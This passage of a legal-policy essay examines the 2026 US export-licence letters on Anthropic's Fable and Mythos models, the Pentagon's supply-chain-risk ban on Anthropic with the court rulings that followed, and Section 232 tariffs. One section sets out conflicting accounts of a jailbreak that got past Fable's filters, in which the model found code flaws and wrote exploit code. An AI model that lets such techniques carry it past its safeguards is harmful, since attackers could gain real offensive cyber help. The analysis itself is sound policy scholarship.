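In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline. A third letter, on 30 June, removed the requirement for both models, and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

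OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. It previewed the model to the government and, at the government's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. OpenAI appears to have limited the June release in response to a request alone, without a letter like Anthropic's.

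### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's filters. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest official account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a company that both the government and Anthropic trusted (reportedly Amazon) demonstrated the technique, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he described the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

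Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

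Anthropic's first statement described the problem as minor. It said officials had given the company only spoken evidence of a technique that consisted, more or less, of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The flaws Fable found were few, simple and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and added that in one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

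These accounts agree that the filters failed but disagree about what the failure proved. Anthropic measured what an attacker would gain over existing tools, and by that measure its case is strong, because it named the models and others who had the Amazon report could repeat the test. An official might worry instead that a filter that failed on an easy task could also fail on a hard one, giving attackers the help of a model that Anthropic itself ranks above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's best answer is that outside and government testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That is reassuring but not proof, and Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually.

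The government has not published its evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This weakens Kessler's position if the letter was also based on CAISI's assessment. However, Anthropic did not answer Sacks's claim, in either of its statements, that it had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model before the letter came.

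As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

### Whether a reply is an export

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world, and the firm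 knows of no precedent for such broad coverage.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, comes from the 2018 Act's rules on emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls and gives telling a person that a licence is required as an example, which helps the government. But the section applies to technology that officials have identified through the process described earlier, which includes public comment, and nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on the June letter.

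Even if both provisions apply, the department must still show that a foreign customer who uses Fable receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch, because the customer gets only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. The deemed-export rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

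BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives neither technology nor source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and companies have relied on them in their planning for years.

The government's most promising answer is distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, gradually transferring some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly do this, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. By the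 same reasoning, the possibility of laborious copying should not make a chat with Fable a release. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code out of the country is still an export. For a customer in Paris, the cloud opinions are a stronger objection to the government's position.

Another theory applies export controls to a model's answers. "Technology" in the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four American developers. Each model produced information that probably counts as controlled military data for at least one category of weapon, though nobody tested the answers by building the weapons.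 The company that runs the model would most likely be the exporter, and could owe civil penalties even if a user had obtained the information through deceptive prompts.

This theory avoids the problem of release, because a customer plainly receives the model's answer. But it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. For example, a licence requirement for outputs would cover instructions for attacking a network, but not a translated contract or a recipe. The letter named the models but no category of output. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

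In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about an existing power. But together with the bureau's own opinions, it leaves the government with the weaker argument on remote access. The government has a better case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights themselves.

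A court may never decide whether the requirement was lawful. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, and HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider negotiating too, since it may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. Courts can hear that kind of claim even though export controls are exempt from ordinary judicial review. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that the department could send another letter at any time. No ruling in the case is publicly known.

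### Licensing without a statute

Critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system that Congress had never approved. The Center for American Progress draws this conclusion because Commerce shut down one company's models, the next company delayed its launch when officials asked, and the administration then approved a date. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because the decision came after customers had started using the model and followed no agreed test of danger. Kessler gave the critics evidence when a congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

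Before the order's effects were clear, Just Security published a prediction that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible statutory backing. Later events showed how an agency can avoid a court challenge. Lutnick cited a statute, the order lasted 18 days, and the company with the most to lose did not sue. OpenAI received only a request, so a judge would have had little to review.

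The case for the letter is that the danger, if real, was immediate. The public had been using Fable for three days, officials believed that its filters did not hold, and writing a new rule would have taken months. Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which can take weeks when a licence is contested. Sending a letter also does not prevent the government from using a better tool later. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list, with technical thresholds, so that every developer knows what concerns the government. Anthropic itself believes that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it follows a transparent process set out in law.

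Urgency justifies acting before giving full reasons, but it does not explain why officials still had not published those reasons after the models became available again, or why the requirement covered users whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Past letters about chips often came shortly before a public restriction, as in 2022, so competitors soon learned what was restricted. After the June letter, the government lifted the restriction and set out its expectations in a document it did not publish.

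The episode also did damage abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on a single supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the next day and advertised that no border could cut it off. Z.ai must have trained the model well before Lutnick wrote his letter, but the letter made the model easier to market.

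### A seven-page framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August they went through it with selected companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Open models are exempt, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering including them.

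Reviewing an open model is useful only before its release, as with published encryption code. An exemption that covers the period before release gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to publish it.

The secrecy also makes the framework less effective as a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the briefings would not take part because they knew too little about it. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, which could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. De Mooy would require published criteria, written reasons, a right of appeal and a deadline after which the developer may release the model by default. Companies do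 appear to be using the process. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

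The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list of records. Officials had found 30, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order from May. The government offered it as its only record on the legal authority for the programme, and withheld it partly as confidential legal advice.

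Officials withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which protects only properly classified information. In August an official had told reporters that the test and the threshold for coverage were classified but the framework was not, according to The Next Web. Either the government classified the framework later or it is claiming an exemption that does not apply, and a judge can require it to explain which. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the records or official release of the framework is publicly known.

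## Barring suppliers and apps: Huawei, TikTok and Anthropic

The June 2026 order limited whom Anthropic could serve. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had used a different power against the company, one that limits what customers may buy. Supplier bans arose from the fear that a hostile state could use a foreign company's products to spy on a country or disable its networks, and for years they mostly targeted Chinese or Russian companies. The Pentagon banned Anthropic, an American company, after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Federal courts have since split, with one ruling against the Pentagon and another for it.

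### From telephone networks to cars

A ban begins with a decision that a supplier is a risk. Congress can make that decision itself by naming the company in a statute, which requires no official finding and gives the company no right to a hearing. Otherwise an official makes the finding, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to reply. The evidence is mostly about what could happen, and officials seldom have to show that the supplier has harmed anyone, because they want the product gone before somebody misuses it. Bans range in scope from one agency's purchases to every sale in the country.

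Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, or hiring contractors that rely on it. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to keep a list of dangerous equipment. The FCC relies on findings by Congress or the security agencies rather than judging the risk itself. Carriers may not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and since November 2022 the FCC has refused to approve new Huawei and ZTE models for sale. Huawei sued over section 889, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2020 because he thought Congress was protecting networks, not punishing a company.

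In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used the Federal Information Security Modernization Act to order civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus programs can read almost everything on a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's help. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States, under supply chain rules based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency that President Trump declared in 2019.

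Commerce applied the same emergency power to connected vehicles in January 2025, but this time it wrote a general rule. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell passenger vehicles that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, and from model year 2030 the ban also covers certain communications hardware. Carmakers could comment on the rule and had years to find other suppliers.

### TikTok and the two interests

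In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. From 19 January 2025, app stores could not offer or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could not support it, unless ByteDance had sold the American business to an owner outside Chinese control. Companies that broke the rule could be fined up to $5,000 per user. Before the law can restrict other apps, the president must find a significant threat to national security, give public notice and report to Congress.

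The government claimed an interest in keeping China from getting TikTok's data on about 170 million Americans, which Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over. It also claimed an interest in stopping China from secretly changing the algorithm that chooses which videos people see, to promote some views and bury others. The second interest is much harder to defend in an American court, because it concerns what people watch and read, which the First Amendment protects.

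The level of scrutiny determines how strong the government's reason must be. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied the intermediate test in *TikTok v. Garland*, which it decided without dissent two days before the ban took effect. Concern about data collection is unrelated to what anyone says on the app, and the Court was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law because of that concern alone. It therefore upheld the law without deciding whether fear of manipulated content could ever justify a ban. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the test was strict enough, and remarked that some people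 would regard covert manipulation as editorial discretion.

TikTok objected that China might never ask for the data. The Court answered that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet obtained American users' data through ByteDance. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese chatbot, which collects whatever people type into it. However, the Act probably would not cover a chatbot, because it applies to apps on which users see one another's posts.

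Trump then declined to enforce the law for a year, until a deal in January 2026 moved the American business into a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. That delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency the government had claimed in court.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, the Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

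In autumn 2025, officials asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the military.

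The disagreement grew worse after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation, and officials began to wonder whether they could rely on the model in combat. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

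On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed two formal findings on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

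### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that both use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Both required him to find in writing that excluding the supplier was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. One of them, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

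| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required before the finding, unless security is urgent |
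| What the ban reaches | Supplies for national security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Section 3252 also bars court review when the Secretary limits what he discloses about a ban. Lawfare set out several ways around this. The bar did not stop Judge Lin from reviewing the ban, and the government put all of its supporting documents on the public docket.

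Neither law supports a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post, and the government admitted that no statute allowed it to forbid all commercial dealings. The Justice Department told Judge Lin that the section 3252 ban left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use Claude to write software for a Pentagon system if they had it under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

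In March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the two posts and the section 3252 finding, and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the section 4713 finding by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

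### Is a refusal manipulation?

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law about hidden attacks. Congress had worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. A company that openly states its contract terms is not making a hidden attack. She reasoned that if stubbornness were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress placed on the power would mean nothing.

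The statute Katsas applied was broader. He read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, which the majority defined as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to the court filing quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product, however good its reasons. The judges said they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two rulings are therefore compatible on this point.

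Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she believed Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a similar criticism, contrasting the dictionary the majority used with Congress's account of the threats it meant to address.

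The words "any person" make section 4713 broader than section 3252, and Katsas was right to give them effect. But his reading of "manipulate" is far too broad. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and every software company arranges how its product works. If all of this counts as manipulation, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. The remaining protection is the requirement that a ban be necessary, and the official who wants the ban decides whether it is.

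### The evidence

The government gave Judge Lin a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new one before use. The government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery, but admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

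She also found that the department had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any.

The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the ban, largely because it considered a different risk, one that did not depend on a secret plot. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and the argument over the overseas operation left officials unsure what it would do next time. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail when soldiers needed it.

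The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. One episode involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the restrictions on the Pentagon were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Amodei had told the department before the ban that he had no objection to Claude's role in the operation. The Pentagon's argument about future risk is stronger. Testers can check only the situations they think of, and a company with strong views about warfare could train a later model to act on those views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the ban on similar grounds and complains that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed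 a brief for the government in the other case.

Officials' conduct also counted against them in California. Judge Lin noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using the company's Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Lin concluded that officials did not genuinely believe Anthropic would poison its software.

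That inference is sound for sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply the army. It is weaker against the theory that succeeded in Washington, because a department can badly need a product and still worry about the conditions attached to it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was an attempt to remove those conditions.

### Speech or contract terms

The government may choose its suppliers but may not punish a company for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements.

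Judge Lin treated the officials' own statements as proof. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also read one government filing as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms on the last day would not have spared Anthropic, because officials would still have feared secret changes to the model.

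In the D.C. Circuit majority's view, Anthropic lost business because it refused a term its customer considered essential. Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing the company's contracts, which supports that view. But he made his final refusal and his public criticism in the same statement, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them provoked the ban.

The difference in scope helps explain the two results. Lin judged a ban across the whole government and an attempted boycott by private companies, neither of which has much to do with a clause in a defence contract. The appeals court reviewed only a decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could use for Pentagon work. The contract explains this narrower measure much better, but it does not explain why officials needed a security label when Amodei had offered to help them move to another supplier.

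### Notice after the ban

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to hear from someone before taking away a right. Judge Lin held that the ban damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and that these harms together entitled it to a hearing. She found no emergency that could excuse the government from holding one. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it could have heard from the company before the danger it feared arose. A hearing might also have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

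Section 4713 allows notice to come later if an urgent security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth found that one did. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the notice on 4 March but the finding only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The D.C. Circuit majority ruled that the department had told the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. The majority considered any procedural fault harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

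This is the least convincing part of the majority's ruling. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which makes the claim of urgency doubtful. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit had also ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Judge Lin cites that decision for the principle that a court cannot presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Without that principle, officials could skip a hearing whenever they had already made up their minds, and the right to one would offer no protection.

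### Where deference ends

A court defers when it gives weight to the government's judgement instead of forming its own. Judges defer most to predictions about foreign threats and military needs, because officials bear the consequences of a mistake and have information and experience that courts lack. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government argued that deference to predictions about foreign threats and military needs was "at its apex", Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reported.

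Judges still decide for themselves what a statute means and what the Constitution protects. Katsas and Lin both did so, and the dispute over "manipulate" was about the meaning of a word, on which a defence secretary has no special expertise. Courts also defer to officials about the danger they have identified, but not about every measure they take against it. A fear about weapons software, for example, cannot justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using a chatbot.

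Cases are hardest when a court suspects that security is not the real reason. Just Security contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the justices accepted a security reason for restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, they rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". Lin followed the census case. Her evidence was unusually strong because Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael wrote the justification the following Monday.

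Judges can also use deference to avoid examining the facts. The best safeguard is a record explaining why a milder measure would not work. In *TikTok*, the government had negotiated for years over a plan to keep American data out of China's reach and could explain why it did not trust the result. In the California case, the Pentagon had only a standard sentence saying it had considered alternatives.

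### The request for a full-court hearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

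In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with the Hesai decision gives the judges another reason to take it. As of early December, no decision on the request is publicly known. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, which had put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

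Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use it. The full court could rule for Anthropic on the lack of notice alone, without deciding what "manipulate" means. That might not help the company much, because in Hesai's case the court left the label in place and told the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon has already reconsidered Anthropic's label once. It reaffirmed the ban on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

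## Economic security: tariffs, investment screening and control of supply

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because officials feared what the company might do to software they were already using. Economic security measures usually address a different fear, that the country will lose its supply of a product it needs, or that the companies able to make it will close or be bought by foreign owners. American statutes rarely let officials act on economic security grounds alone. Officials usually have to present these risks as threats to national security, which Congress has made fairly easy to do.

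### From lost jobs to a security finding

Section 232, the tariff power described earlier, grew out of a 1955 law. Justice Thurgood Marshall traced its history in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). Producers of coal, lead, zinc and laboratory scales had told Congress that imports were hurting industries the country would need in a war. Congress let the president restrict such imports, and in 1958 it added a list of factors for officials to weigh.

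Some of these factors concern defence directly, such as whether American factories can meet the armed forces' projected needs. Others are economic, because the law links the nation's economic welfare to its security. Officials must consider unemployment, lost government revenue and lost skills or investment, then decide whether "such weakening of our internal economy may impair the national security". They can therefore reason from a factory's loss of sales to imports to a threat to the nation. The U.S. Congress never said how serious the weakening must be, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) notes that the section does not define national security.

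The Commerce Secretary does not need the Defense Secretary's agreement, and holds public hearings only if they seem appropriate. Missing a deadline carries no penalty, as the trade specialist William Reinsch points out in CSIS's *Section 232 Explained*. By July 2026 five investigations were overdue. The president can reject a finding, as Trump did with uranium in his first term, or negotiate with exporting countries. If talks produce no agreement within 180 days, the president must take other action or publish the reasons for not acting.

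### Oil

In 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower used the 1958 version of the law to set quotas on foreign oil. He wanted American companies to produce and refine more, but consumption grew faster than production, and the next three presidents each had to let in more oil. The quotas also had a drawback as a security measure, because each barrel they kept out had to come from American wells, which left less in the ground for an emergency.

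Richard Nixon replaced the quotas with import fees in 1973. In January 1975, when foreign oil met well over a third of American demand, Treasury Secretary William Simon completed a new investigation in ten days. He held no hearing, because he thought one would interfere with national security. President Gerald Ford then added a fee of $1 a barrel, which later doubled.

Eight north-eastern states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued. They argued that the power to "adjust" imports covered quotas but not fees, and that if it did cover fees, Congress had given away too much of its authority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a president could act only after a finding of a threat, and only as far as he thought necessary to remove it. The Court also contrasted national security with the "national interest", a broader ground that the Senate had approved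 in 1962 and Congress had then dropped. It gave no example of something that would serve the national interest but not count as national security.

Later presidents used Section 232 to embargo crude oil from Iran in 1979 and Libya in 1982, according to an earlier edition of the briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2020). In 1980 Congress gave itself a special procedure for overturning measures on oil, but it has never extended that procedure to other goods, such as steel or chips.

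### Steel

Before 2017 officials found a threat in only nine of 26 cases, and eight of the nine concerned oil. When the Commerce Department examined iron ore and semi-finished steel in 2001, it read national security broadly enough to cover industries "critical to minimum operations of the economy and government", but recommended no action. Clinton had used almost the same phrase for infrastructure in 1998.

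In January 2018 the department used the same definition and reached the opposite result. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Steel on the National Security* (2018) reported that imports met more than 30 per cent of American demand and that employment in the industry had fallen by 35 per cent since 2000. Mills were using about 72 per cent of their capacity. Officials thought mills needed to use 80 per cent to stay profitable and keep investing, and calculated that a 24 per cent tariff on all foreign steel would raise use to that level. Trump chose 25 per cent for steel and 10 per cent for aluminium.

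Defense Secretary James Mattis had told Commerce that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American production of each metal, and that imports did not stop them from getting it. Commerce's finding therefore depended on the wider economy. The Heritage Foundation's *President Should Reject Flawed Commerce Report on Steel Tariffs* objects that the 2018 report is not really about national security. The officials had a reasonable answer, since a long war could require far more steel than is ordered in peacetime, and a closed furnace is slow to replace. But the largest foreign supplier was Canada, an ally that borders the United States, and it is hard to see how Canadian steel would become unavailable in a war.

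Trump raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries in 2025. They now also apply to many products made from the metals, and in June 2026 he added steel racks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum*. By September 2026 his second administration had opened 13 new investigations and concluded nine, finding a threat to national security in all nine. In October Trump acted on robots and industrial machinery, but he ordered negotiations instead of an immediate tariff, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026).

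### A chip tariff that spares data centres

The Commerce Department opened its semiconductor investigation in April 2025 and sent Trump its findings in December. He summarised them in a proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The United States buys about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about a tenth of those it needs. Missiles, power grids and pacemakers all contain chips. Under the findings, importing the chips that run AI threatens national security if it "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain".

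Trump therefore imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the chips still covered as those not intended for use in the United States. Gulf News' *Trump slaps 25% tariff on some semiconductor imports* reported that these include chips passing through on their way to other countries, and that Trump said the government would collect a quarter of their value.

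An import duty gives the government a way to collect its share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The January licensing rules require an American laboratory to test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan enter the United States first and incur the duty. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's proclamation rules that out for these chips.

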